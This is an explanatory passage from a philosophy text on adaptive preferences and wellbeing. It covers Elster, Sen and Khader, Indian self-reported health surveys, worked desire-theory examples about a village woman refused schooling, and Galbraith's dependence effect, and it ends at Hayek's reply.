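Elster thought adaptation was bad because it undermines autonomy, roughly a person's control over her own life. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but finds Elster's explanation lacking. He argues that adaptive preferences result from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Covert influence undermines her autonomy because she has decided less fully for herself what to prefer.

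Not knowing where a preference came from does not by itself make it adaptive. A man may not know that he likes jazz because his aunt played it when he was a child, but he could find out and still like it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he found out that he calls them sour only because they are out of reach. The dancer's change of preference involves no such concealment. Colburn even allows her to use covert methods, provided she decides to use them herself. If willpower failed, for example, she could go to someone with the skill to change her preferences without her noticing.

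Colburn takes an intermediate case from the philosopher David Zimmerman. Someone whose options have shrunk drastically may knowingly try to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. For example, a prisoner serving a life sentence might train himself to stop wanting visitors. Zimmerman worries that Elster can't distinguish this "self-abnegation" from harmless character planning. Appealing to covert influence doesn't obviously help, because the prisoner hides nothing from himself. His case presumably troubles us because he is in prison, but neither Elster's definition nor Colburn's refers to how bad a person's circumstances are.

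### Definitions that mention deprivation

In his lectures *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people in bad circumstances may have the courage to desire only a little. His examples are the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute and the tamed housewife. They limit their desires to what is feasible because they have no hope of more and fear disappointment. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen adds that this makes sense from their position, since it spares them a lot of frustration. They may also be unaware that society could change, or accept its inequalities as legitimate.

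Unlike the fox, these people may still value what they have given up as much as before. Sen distinguishes valuing something from desiring it, and says people may lack a desire only because they lack hope. A destitute man can stop wanting to see a doctor while still thinking medical care is well worth having.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum measures preferences against a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things. As Robeyns summarises her view, people have adaptive preferences if they don't want the things on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. On Serene Khader's definition, which Robeyns considers more systematic, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we don't think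 she would have formed it in good ones. Khader leaves the idea of flourishing vague and limits it to the basics, on which cultures agree more.

Suppose a woman eats after her husband and sons have finished, when little food is left. She is undernourished but wants no more than she gets, because she grew up in a house where women ate this way and has never thought to wish for anything else. On Khader's definition, her preference is adaptive, assuming that she would have wanted a full meal if she had grown up with enough food. It is also adaptive on Nussbaum's definition, since nourishment is on Nussbaum's list and habit explains why the woman doesn't want more of it. But Elster's mechanism, as Robeyns describes it, requires a person to reject a desire she can't satisfy, and this woman never had one. If she had begged for more as a girl, without success, and had gradually come to believe that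 she had a small appetite, she would fit Elster's definition too, even though she would now eat and want the same amount. Sen's account probably covers both versions, because he mentions habit as well as hopelessness.

Elster's definition also covers some people whom Khader's leaves out. A rich man who fails to get into a club, and then decides that its members are bores, is a clear case of sour grapes. But he can flourish without the club, so he has no adaptive preference in Khader's sense.

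How common adaptive preferences are therefore depends on the definition, and the definitions require different evidence. Identifying Elster's kind requires knowing how a person came to want what she wants, while identifying Khader's requires a standard of flourishing and a guess about what the person would have wanted in a different life.

Khader warns that outsiders may blame someone's psychology for what is really a lack of options, overlook a trade-off she is making, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Suppose the woman who eats last would love a bigger meal but wants her children to have the food. An observer who saw only how little she took might wrongly conclude that she had adapted to hunger.

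### Wants, feelings and ratings

Much of the supposed evidence for adaptation comes from surveys in which people in bad circumstances say they are fine. They might say this for several reasons. For example, many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, which often surprises people without disabilities. A keen climber who loses the use of her legs might rate her life at 8 out of 10 before the accident, 4 soon afterwards, and 8 again three years later.

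Her desires may have changed, so that she no longer cares about climbing and is absorbed in building boats. Or she may want to climb as much as ever but no longer grieve over it. Sen finds nothing puzzling in a person who says that she still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. She may also be using the scale differently. If she used to compare herself with other climbers and now compares herself with the people she met in hospital, her new 8 may describe a life that she would once have called a 5. Or perhaps neither her desires nor her use of the scale has changed, and her life really is much better than it was in the first months because she now has a ramp at her flat, a good wheelchair and a job.

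Suppose a disabled woman who once wanted to climb now builds boats and rates her life at 8. She has an adaptive preference only if her desires have changed, and even then the definitions may disagree. If she deliberately worked at losing interest in climbing, that was character planning, which Elster distinguishes from adaptive preference formation. If she is flourishing as a boat-builder, her preference fails Khader's first condition, that an adaptive preference be inconsistent with basic flourishing. Someone who hears her rating and assumes she must have lowered her expectations may be failing to recognise that her life is good.

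Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking different questions. They could ask what she would give up to climb again, as evidence of her desires, and ask about her mood at random moments, as evidence of her feelings. To check how she uses the scale, they could ask her to rate a vignette, a short description of an imaginary person's situation. If she rated the vignette 4 before the accident and rates it 7 now, her standards have shifted. In 2012, Prinja and colleagues recommended vignettes to help interpret health surveys, in which people with different expectations may give different answers about the same condition. Sen's statistical evidence for adaptation comes largely from health surveys of this kind.

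### Who reports being ill?

In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, investigators asked people in Bengal about their health. Many widowers complained of being in "indifferent health", but hardly any widows did. Sen cites the contrast as a sign that deprived women come to accept illness and discomfort as part of life. The survey is almost certainly Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

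Sen has good reason to doubt that the widows were so much healthier than the widowers. Indian women have tended to die at higher rates than men until their late thirties, and in 1987 he calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. But the comparison doesn't show that the widows' preferences had adapted to poor health. A widow might feel just as ill as a widower but think it improper to complain to a stranger. She might not have spoken to the investigators, since one member of an Indian household often answers health questions for the others, as Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap point out in *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017). Some of the widowers may have been in worse health because they had lost the wives who cooked for them and nursed them. And even if the widows had become used to feeling ill, they might still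 have wanted to feel well.

Sen's comparison of Indian states is stronger evidence because it compares what people say about their health with how long they live. In the early 1990s, life expectancy at birth was above 70 in Kerala and 57 in India as a whole. Yet Kerala had by far the highest rate of reported illness of any state, while Bihar, where schools and clinics were very poor, had one of the lowest. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans for the same diseases. Taken at face value, these reports would mean that people were healthier in Bihar than in the United States.

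Srinivasan and colleagues found that this pattern lasted in India's National Sample Surveys from 1953–54 to 2014, with Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Punjab well above the national average for self-reported illness and Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan far below it. But the definition of illness changed over that time. In the 1950s surveyors looked for observable signs, such as a day or more in bed or an inability to carry on with normal activities. From about 1960 they counted people as ill if they felt ill, which makes the answers depend more on what people think of as normal.

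Sen attributes the differences to education and medical care. People who can read and who live near a clinic are better at recognising an illness that a doctor could treat. This explanation is plausible, but it describes a lack of information rather than sour grapes. A man in Bihar who takes his cough for a normal part of getting older still wants to be healthy, but he doesn't know that the cough is a treatable illness. Informed-desire theories can accommodate his case because they count what he would want if he knew.

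Age may also explain part of the pattern. In a 2002 study of Kerala, Dilip found that the odds of illness were about four times as high for people over sixty as for young adults. A state where people live past 70 has more old people, so it may really have more illness at any given time.

A better test is to compare individuals. If deprivation stops people from noticing or mentioning their illnesses, we might expect poorer people to report fewer of them. Dilip's study fits this, since people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* describes the same tendency in Indian surveys generally. But Subramanian and colleagues, whose 2009 study Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, found the reverse in national surveys carried out between 1995 and 2004. People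 with no formal education had 1.49 times the odds of reporting an illness that more educated people had (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.56). If 20 in every 100 more educated people reported an illness, about 27 in every 100 people with no formal education would. Their odds of reporting sickness in the previous fifteen days were about 2.5 times those of people who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness in the 2014 survey.

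The pattern between states therefore doesn't hold between individuals across India, so it is a mistake to cite Kerala and Bihar as proof that poor people don't complain. But deprived people can report more illness than others and still leave much of it out. Suppose that 40 out of 100 labourers are ill and 20 of them say so, while 16 out of 100 clerks are ill and 15 say so. The labourers report more illness, but the survey misses half of the ill labourers and only one of the 16 ill clerks. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to examine respondents for illness.

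*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared survey answers about hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same individuals. The answers substantially understated how common both conditions were. This is much better evidence of under-reporting than a comparison of states, but it is weak evidence of adaptation. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many people who have it would say they don't, even if they had high standards for their health.

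Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, come closer to isolating people's standards. They used a 1995–96 survey that recorded old people's ratings of their own health along with more objective signs of disability and illness, so they could look for differences in the ratings that differences in health didn't explain. They found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health. Old women in different parts of India may therefore mean different things by "good health". That is a reason to distrust comparisons of their ratings, but it doesn't show that women in some regions care less about being well.

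### Evidence about what people want

There is less evidence about desires themselves. Sen mentions the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars have concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen replies that women's perceptions vary a good deal even within these societies, and can change sharply when women take paid work outside the home or become involved in politics. If he is right, women's circumstances affect what they see as their interests. But a woman who answers by describing her family may also be telling the truth, if what she wants most is for her family to do well.

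Tania Burchardt's 2009 study of aspirations and choices used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year. As Robeyns reports it, young people who could say what they wanted to achieve had aspirations that depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. Differences in how people use a rating scale can't explain this second finding, because leaving school is an action.

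It is harder to say why they leave. A girl from a poor family may have stopped wanting to go to university after deciding that she would never get in, or she may never have considered it. But she may also want to go and need a wage more, which is a trade-off, not an adapted preference. Robeyns accepts that large surveys can show whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, but she doubts that researchers can always correct the data for unjust adaptation.

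Robeyns thinks that adaptive preferences are real, and cites actual groups of women whom Khader describes. It is much less certain how widespread they are. Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, notes that the idea has become popular in development ethics, but judges that the evidence gives it "only limited support" and is often hard to interpret. That judgement seems fair, since much of the evidence concerns health reports.

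Small projects can sometimes learn more by talking to people at length. Khader advises development workers who suspect an adaptive preference to work out with the people who have it how it affects their basic flourishing, before looking for a way to change it. Ina Conradie took a similar approach with women in a South African township. If a woman begins to want a full meal once she learns that she could have one, a lack of options had probably kept her from wanting it. Her change of mind isn't proof, since a persuasive visitor can also talk people into wanting things. If she learns all about the alternatives and still wants what she wanted before, her preference may never have been adaptive.

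## Is a person well off if she gets what she has learned to settle for?

Suppose a woman lives in a village whose only school refuses girls. She wants an education for its own sake, with a strength of 9. She also wants a quiet home, with a strength of 4, and she has one. On the simple desire theory, her wellbeing is 4 − 9 = −5. Over the years she stops wanting an education, and her wellbeing rises by 9 to +4, although the school still refuses her and she still can't read.

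Many critics of desire theories think this can't be right. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can stop wanting something because she can't have it, while nothing else in her situation changes.
2. If wellbeing is the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, losing a frustrated desire in this way makes her better off.
3. Losing a desire in this way does not make her better off.
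4. Therefore, wellbeing is not the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires.

The argument is valid, so a desire theorist has to reject one of the premises.

### Has she really stopped wanting it?

The first premise only has to describe a possible case, because a theory of what wellbeing consists in should be correct about anyone who could exist. The argument would therefore work even if adaptation were rare. The weakness of the survey evidence bears on the measurement question of how often people's reports mislead us.

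But the premise does require that the woman has lost her desire, and people who seem to have given up on something often still want it. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) describes several ways this can happen. A girl who comes to believe that study is wrong for girls may still want to study but resist the temptation. Someone who has learned that nothing she does helps, or that her wishes don't matter, may stop acting on a desire without losing it. Other people work up a dislike of what they can't have and dwell on its defects whenever they think of it. But if it suddenly becomes available, they readily admit they always wanted it.

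If the woman is like any of these people, she still wants schooling and is at −5. Desire theorists and their critics then agree about how she is doing, and only her behaviour is misleading.

Breakey contrasts these cases with what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to want what we are unlikely to get. Here the person really loses the desire, because keeping it was making her unhappy. She may do this deliberately or hardly notice it. Unlike the fox in the fable, she needn't persuade herself of anything false, and can still think that school is good for those who want it. The argument against desire theories requires that the woman has lost her desire in this way, so let us assume that she would turn down a place at the school without regret.

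The second premise is true of the simple theory, because removing a frustrated desire of strength 9 always adds 9. It is also true of the stronger version that counts only genuine attractions and requires awareness, because the woman finds her home appealing and knows she has it, and school no longer appeals to her.

Some desire theories avoid the premise. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, discusses Sidgwick's version, which judges a person's future by what she would want *now* if she had perfect foresight. If we ask the woman at twelve, when she longs for school, a future without it scores low however content she will be, but if we ask her at forty, the rest of the same life scores high. This version escapes the argument only by making the answer depend on when we ask, and most desire theorists would rather dispute the third premise.

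### Is she no better off?

The third premise is easy to confuse with the claim that the woman is not well off, but she could be badly off and still be better off than before. Breakey gives four reasons why hopeless desires make people unhappy: they lead to disappointment, cause anxiety about things beyond our control, can be unpleasant to have, like an itch, and compete with desires we could satisfy. A friend who found the woman still grieving about school at thirty might well hope, for her sake, that she would get over it.

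So the third premise is doubtful if we take it literally. A critic might reply that getting over the longing helps her only because she feels better, whereas on the desire theory she would gain the full 9 points even if the longing had never hurt. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, and a hedonist could make it too, but it doesn't show that adapting did her no good.

The critic can also compare her with someone else. Suppose a woman in the next valley went to school, which satisfied a desire of strength 9, and has a quiet home, which satisfies one of strength 4. She also wants to be a judge, a desire of strength 12, and has failed. Her total is 9 + 4 − 12 = +1, so the desire theory implies that she is worse off than the woman who can't read. An objective theorist who thinks knowledge is good for people will probably disagree. A desire theorist can rightly answer that an educated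 person whose main ambition has failed may be having a bad time, but this hardly settles which of the two lives is better.

### The life she could have had

A better reply for the desire theorist is that the woman's +4 measures how she is doing now. It doesn't measure what the school's refusal cost her. To find that, we have to compare her life with the one she would have had if the school had admitted her. If she had kept her quiet home as well, she would have stood at 9 + 4 = +13. Over ten years, the possibilities look like this:

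| What happens | Wellbeing each year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| The school admits her | +13 | +130 |
| It refuses her, and after two years she stops wanting to go | −5 for two years, then +4 | +22 |
| It refuses her, and she never stops wanting to go | −5 | −50 |

She loses 108 points because of the refusal, even though she adapts. She would have lost 180 if she hadn't adapted. The theory therefore implies that adapting reduced the damage but left most of it in place, which seems sensible.

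Other defenders of desire-based theories also think these theories can account for adaptation. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the most natural theory based on people's actual attitudes can explain why the wellbeing of those who have adapted isn't limited to getting what they now want. Barrett (2021), in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, defends a "totalist" desire theory against critics who think no desire theory gives plausible results when people gain or lose desires, and suggests that this theory may also account for adaptive desires.

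If a council gave out school places according to how much people said they wanted them, the woman would now get none. She would be reporting her desires accurately, but the council would learn little about how much schooling would have benefited her, because that depends on desires she would have had in a different life. So even someone who accepts the desire theory has good reason not to use people's present wants to measure what a new opportunity is worth to them.

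However, the reply works only if schooling would have led to more satisfaction. Suppose it would have given her an ambition of strength 12 to practise medicine, but the hospitals don't employ women. Her total would then have been +1, like the disappointed judge's, so the theory implies that she was lucky to be turned away from school. A desire theorist can point out that if the hospitals had also employed women, her total would have been 9 + 4 + 12 = +25, so the theory implies that the two barriers together were bad for her. But it still implies that a reformer who can open only the school should leave it shut, at least if the effects on this woman are all that matter.

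Adaptation can also make the comparison show no loss at all. If the woman not only loses interest in school but also comes to love her quiet home with a strength of 13, then according to the theory she is as well off as she would have been if the school had admitted her.

### Injustice without low wellbeing

A desire theorist could reply that we are troubled by the injustice. The school wronged the woman by refusing her because she was a girl, and her later contentment doesn't undo that. We already think that people can be wronged without being made worse off. A state that takes the vote away from a man who never votes, and never would, has wronged him even if his life doesn't change.

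This is probably part of the explanation, but not every desire theorist can use it. Elster was arguing against utilitarians, and a utilitarian who equates wellbeing with satisfied desire can't condemn the school for an injustice that makes nobody worse off.

We can also change the example so that nobody has wronged her. Suppose the school would have admitted her, but a flood destroyed the only bridge to it and the village couldn't afford another. She loses interest in school just as before. If she still seems to be missing something good, injustice can't be the whole explanation.

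### Is adaptation the problem?

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. If he is right, the adaptation itself isn't what is wrong in the flood example, though it may seem to be.

Comparing the woman with an imaginary neighbour helps show why. The school was happy to admit the neighbour, but she had never cared for lessons and wanted only a quiet home. She has one, so her score is also +4. From now on, the two women want the same things and get them.

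If we distrust the first woman's +4 but accept the neighbour's, then a desire's history must affect how much good it does to satisfy it. But many harmless desires have a similar history. Breakey mentions Nussbaum's example of children who wish they could fly and give up the wish because people can't. These children have also adapted their desires to what is possible, and they are better for it.

If we distrust both scores, the first woman's adaptation is irrelevant. We are objecting that a life without schooling lacks something good, whether or not the person wants it. That objection relies on an objective theory of wellbeing, and it applies equally to Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. The argument from adaptive preferences therefore adds less to the case against desire theories than its fame suggests.

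Adaptation does affect how good a preference is as evidence of what would suit someone, though. The neighbour could have gone to school and didn't want to, which is some reason to think it wouldn't have suited her. The first woman's indifference is much weaker evidence, because she would probably have lost interest even if school would have suited her very well.

### Leaving it to her

The philosopher Donald Bruckner hopes to separate good adaptive preferences from bad ones without relying on a list of what is good for people. On his test, which Breakey quotes, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. How she acquired the preference doesn't matter, provided she could "autonomously" keep it.

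Breakey's example of Amy supports this. Her parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. She would suffer a real loss if someone stopped her from playing, despite how she came to love it.

The woman in the village could pass or fail Bruckner's test. She might reflect that she only told herself she didn't care to stop minding, and wish she hadn't. Or she might decide that she likes her life and is glad to be rid of the old longing. This distinction seems worth making, but is harder to turn into an account of wellbeing. A test like this can discount desires a person has, but the woman's problem is that she no longer wants to go to school. If her desire for a quiet home failed the test and we stopped counting it, her score would fall from +4 to 0, but there would still be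 no frustrated desire for school to count.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes judging a person's welfare by her "extended preferences", which cover alternatives in which her circumstances differ, what she wants differs, or both. He thinks it is centrally important to people to have the preferences they want to have. A woman who no longer wants to go to school might still rank a life in which she wants schooling and gets it above a life in which she neither wants it nor gets it. On this view, she would be missing out by her own standards.

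But if she grew up hearing that studying makes women miserable, she may prefer not to want to study. Voorhoeve therefore relies on the preferences she would have after ideally rational and well-informed deliberation. His view then faces the same difficulties as informed-desire theories, which are particularly serious in her case.

### What she can imagine

Suppose the woman would want school with a strength of 9 if she fully appreciated what it offers. An informed-desire theory counts this desire both before and after she adapts, so her wellbeing stays at −5. The second premise of the argument from adaptive preferences is therefore false on this version of the desire theory, and the argument fails.

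This result implies that losing her hopeless longing did not benefit her, except through any effect on her other desires, and that seems wrong for the reasons Breakey gives. It also assumes that information would revive the desire. But her brothers may have gone to the school and told her all about it. If she stopped caring because she had no chance of going, more facts may not make her care again.

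Deprivation can also limit what a person is able to appreciate vividly, however many facts she knows. Someone who has never read a novel can't learn from a description what it is like to be lost in one. To give the woman in the village that kind of understanding, we would have to imagine her after years of reading, and then we would be asking what an educated woman would want. The educated woman would very likely want an education. But her upbringing has shaped her preferences too, and people who have spent years at school tend to be fond of what they learned there, so it isn't obvious that she is the better judge of what would be good for the woman in the village.

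*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) responds to several objections, including that reconstructing people's informed preferences isn't feasible. If the only difficulty were finding out what the woman would want if she were fully informed, that would be a problem for measurement, and the theory could still be true. The more serious worry is that there may be several equally good ways to imagine her fully informed, and that she would want different things in each.

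Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to use any ideal conditions to erase or replace the attitudes of people who have adapted, and that adaptive preferences are a reason not to idealise. That seems right about this woman. We can already explain most of what she lost by comparing her life with the one she would have had, and that comparison uses desires she once had.

### The girl and the woman

We still reach conflicting answers about her life when we judge it by her desires at twelve and at forty. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that both answers can be right. ("Prudentially" means in terms of a person's own good.) The same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in her life and bad for her from another.

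Terlazzo's argument depends on transformative experiences, which change a person so much that different things become good for her. Growing up at home without school may be one. If it has changed the woman, a quiet home may now be better for her than the alternatives. But when she was a girl and hadn't yet changed, a different transformative experience might have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that this is true on most of the widely defended theories of wellbeing, so it isn't a problem only for desire theories.

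In the school example, suppose that when the woman is forty, a well-meaning official sends her to live at a college in the city. She doesn't want to study, and she loses the quiet home she does want, so her score falls by 8 points, from +4 to −4. When she was twelve and still longed for school, a place there would have raised her score by 18 points, from −5 to +13. A government could therefore reasonably open its schools to all girls without sending their mothers to college.

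The official might object that the woman would soon learn to love college. If so, her score would rise again, and a desire theorist would have to take that into account. But the official would then be the one changing her desires to match what she was getting.

### A pill instead of a school

If we can count desires a school or college would give someone, it is hard to see why we shouldn't count desires a drug would give her. Suppose a pill removes a girl's longing for school and makes her want a quiet home with a strength of 13. She has a quiet home, so her wellbeing is +13, the same as if the school had admitted her. A government that cared only about its citizens' wellbeing, as the simple theory defines it, could give girls the pill and save the cost of teaching them.

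Heathwood accepts the principle behind this and argues that changing a person's desires to fit the world is just as good for her as changing the world to fit her desires. Dorsey disagrees in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), which describes Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and could now become one. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

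But Dorsey also accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, so his example is not an objection to desire theories of wellbeing. He uses it to argue that what someone has reason to do for her own sake can differ from what would make her life go best, a claim Heathwood finds paradoxical.

Heathwood suspects that irrelevant features of the case make the pill look bad. Most of us dislike the idea of mind-altering drugs, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and going into space seems a greater achievement than flying a plane. He therefore gives a case without these features, in which a man called Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white now but would come to prefer grey if he thought a little longer, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. It doesn't seem to matter whether he chooses now or keeps thinking, even though more thinking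 would, like Faith's pill, create a new preference that he then satisfies.

Dorsey holds that a fact can't be a reason for doing something if it becomes a reason only because you do it. Heathwood's last example counts against this. Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He doesn't now care about the weather, or about whether he will like it later. Clearly he should take the drug that would make him prefer cold weather. Yet the reason is that he will then like the climate he lives in, and he will like it only if he takes that drug.

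These examples show that giving someone a desire and satisfying it can be good for him. They give less support to handing out pills in place of schooling, because the choice between white and grey doesn't seem to matter. Heathwood can fairly set aside the impression that being an astronaut is a greater achievement, since he and Dorsey both reject objective theories. But an objective theorist will say that this impression was accurate, and that the pill is bad for the girls because it deprives them of an education.

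A pill could also take away things a person already loves. Richard Arneson imagined being happily married, with family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and being offered a pill that would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would be more satisfied over his lifetime if he took it. St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, argues that taking the pill would still be worse for Arneson if he would prefer to keep his attachments. Satisfying the new desires can't make up for abandoning the old ones, because he would have the new desires only if he took the pill.

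St. Jules concludes that we should favour satisfying the preferences people have but be neutral about creating new preferences that are satisfied, a distinction that goes back to Brian Barry. This "preference-affecting" view rules out the pill for a girl who still wants to go to school, because the new strength of her desire for a quiet home doesn't count in the pill's favour. But the view doesn't obviously help with the woman who adapted on her own. She gained no new desire, and her score rose because she lost an old one. To deny that she is at +4, St. Jules would have to keep counting a desire she no longer has, and then explain why a man isn't worse off at forty for never having become the astronaut he wanted to be at five. The view is more convincing as advice about whether to change someone's desires than as a measure of her wellbeing afterwards.

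In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) describes an extreme version of the pill, a machine that alters a person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she becomes lethargic because there is nothing she wants to change. Forrester thinks the machine would clearly be bad for her, yet a desire theory implies that she could hardly be better off.

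He argues that desire theorists are naturally led to this result. If we judge a change in a person's desires by her old desires, almost every change is a mistake, including those that come with growing up. This gives theorists a reason to judge the change by her new desires instead. Someone who could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby should then prefer to want the hobby, because she is much more likely to get it. By the same reasoning, the best desires for her to have are those that are already satisfied.

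One reply is that a person's desires should change only in ways that make them more coherent. Forrester objects that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five, and that somebody with no desires has a perfectly coherent set. Coherence might give a person a reason not to enter the machine, but it wouldn't show that she would be worse off inside.

Forrester's own solution is to hold that desires can fit their objects or fail to, as fear fits something dangerous. The good of a satisfied desire then depends on how fitting it is as well as how strong it is:

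good of a satisfied desire = strength × fittingness

If the machine makes someone want a massacre that is taking place, and her desire has a strength of 10 and a fittingness of 0, the massacre adds nothing to her wellbeing. Forrester admits that this gives up the idea that wellbeing depends only on a person's own attitudes. What is fitting can still differ between individuals. For example, it is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him.

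Forrester's account handles the case of the machine better than that of the woman in the village. Her desire for a quiet home is not unfitting, so she would keep most or all of her 4 points. To explain what is missing from her life, Forrester would need to compare it with the life she could have had, or add that not wanting an education is itself bad for her.

A desire theorist who counts only genuine attraction might doubt that the machine's user would be lethargic, because people who are enthusiastic about their lives usually aren't. But we could redesign the machine so that she happily and energetically does whatever she was going to do anyway. If she still seems badly off, something other than lethargy must explain why.

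Desire theories may also lose some of their advantage over hedonism. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if Nozick's experience machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is a serious problem for desire theorists too. For example, if a pill made someone want nothing except pleasant experiences, she would get everything she wanted by plugging into the machine.

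Heathwood's position is consistent, but it is more plausible for small changes than for large ones. Few people would deny that learning to like Fargo's weather is good for someone who has to live there. But he must also say that a girl who gives up her education for a pill loses nothing, as long as her total desire satisfaction is the same. That is much harder to accept than the claim that a woman was better off for getting over her longing.

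### Is it insulting to call a preference adaptive?

Telling someone that her preference is adaptive can sound like telling her that she doesn't know her own mind. She may also be unable to rebut the claim, since a critic may treat her saying that she is happy with her life as further evidence that she has adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's good opinion of their own lives in this way, because doing so already assumes that disability is bad for them.

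However, the term needn't imply that anything is wrong with the person. On Breakey's account, giving up a hopeless desire is often wise and can be an exercise of autonomy, even when it falls far short of Stoic training. People who burn old photographs after a break-up, or tell themselves to make the best of things, are taking some control over what they want. A desire theorist who compares the woman's life with the one she could have had doesn't need to question her judgement. She can be right that she is content even if the school has left her much worse off than she would otherwise have been.

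An objective theorist has to disagree with her if she says she is missing nothing, but can do so without holding her in contempt.

Ignoring the history of her preference can also be disrespectful. Suppose the village council asks women whether they want the school to admit girls, is told they don't, and keeps the rule excluding them. The women made the best of being refused, and the council now uses that as a reason to refuse their daughters. Breakey suggests that we can accept adaptive preferences as autonomous, and as giving their holders good reasons to act, while being cautious about their role in politics. The woman's lack of interest in school is an excellent reason not to make her attend, but it hardly justifies keeping other girls out.

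## Does a desire count for less if society or advertising produced it?

Critics of rich societies tend to worry about people who start wanting something because somebody is selling it. This is the opposite of the case of the woman in the village, who stopped wanting something because she couldn't have it. An induced desire is one that advertising, social pressure or another party's design has produced. If a company makes people want porcelain owls and then sells them porcelain owls, it has satisfied their desire, but we may doubt that it has done them any good.

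### Galbraith's dependence effect

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith turned this doubt into an argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958, updated 1998). He was attacking the assumption that a rich country benefits its people by producing ever more goods. Common sense suggests that extra goods matter less as people get richer, because they buy the most important things first. A man who once needed a roof that didn't leak now spends his money on cable television and "eccentric loafers". But economists refused to say that the loafers did less for him than the roof, since he has changed in the meantime and nobody can compare his states of mind at the two dates. Galbraith found this hard to believe but admitted that he couldn't disprove it, so he asked where the desire for the loafers came from. His argument runs roughly as follows:

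1. The case for producing more goods is that they will satisfy wants that people have.
2. In a rich society, producing goods also creates many of the wants that the goods satisfy.
3. Satisfying a want doesn't count in favour of a process that created the want.
4. Therefore, we can't assume that people in a rich society are better off when it produces more.

Galbraith thinks production creates wants partly through emulation. People want what they see their neighbours own, and the more everyone has, the more each person needs to keep up. Producers also create wants deliberately, through advertising and salesmanship. American advertisers spent about $110 billion in 1987, though he accepts that not all of it was spent on creating wants.

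To support the third step, Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. We would have every reason to find him whatever he craved. But if he had raised the demons himself, and satisfying his passions only stirred the demons up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith accepts wants with bizarre or even immoral origins, and objects only when satisfying wants also creates them. He compares this to a squirrel trying to keep up with a wheel that its own running turns.

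Galbraith draws a fairly modest conclusion from this, that welfare may be the same at a high level of production as at a lower one. But he adds that if nobody would want a product without the effort to make them want it, its utility apart from that effort is zero.

On the simple desire theory, satisfying a desire that advertising created can leave someone better off than before, contrary to Galbraith's image of the squirrel on its wheel. Suppose a woman has never thought about porcelain owls, and an advertisement makes her want a set for its own sake with a strength of 6. Her wellbeing falls from 0 to −6 until she gets the set, then rises to +6 if she still wants it. She would only return to 0 if satisfying a desire did no more than remove a lack. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended that view in the 1990s and called it antifrustrationism. Galbraith seems to assume something like it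 when he writes that production "only fills a void that it has itself created".

But his modest conclusion can be true even on the simple theory, because advertisements also reach people who can't afford the product. If 100 people come to want owls and only 30 can buy them, the total is 30 × 6 − 70 × 6 = −240. Emulation may be even worse, because no amount of car production will satisfy two neighbours who each want to have the bigger car.

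### Hayek's reply

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that production creates wants, and thought it creates almost all of them. In his view, our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it.

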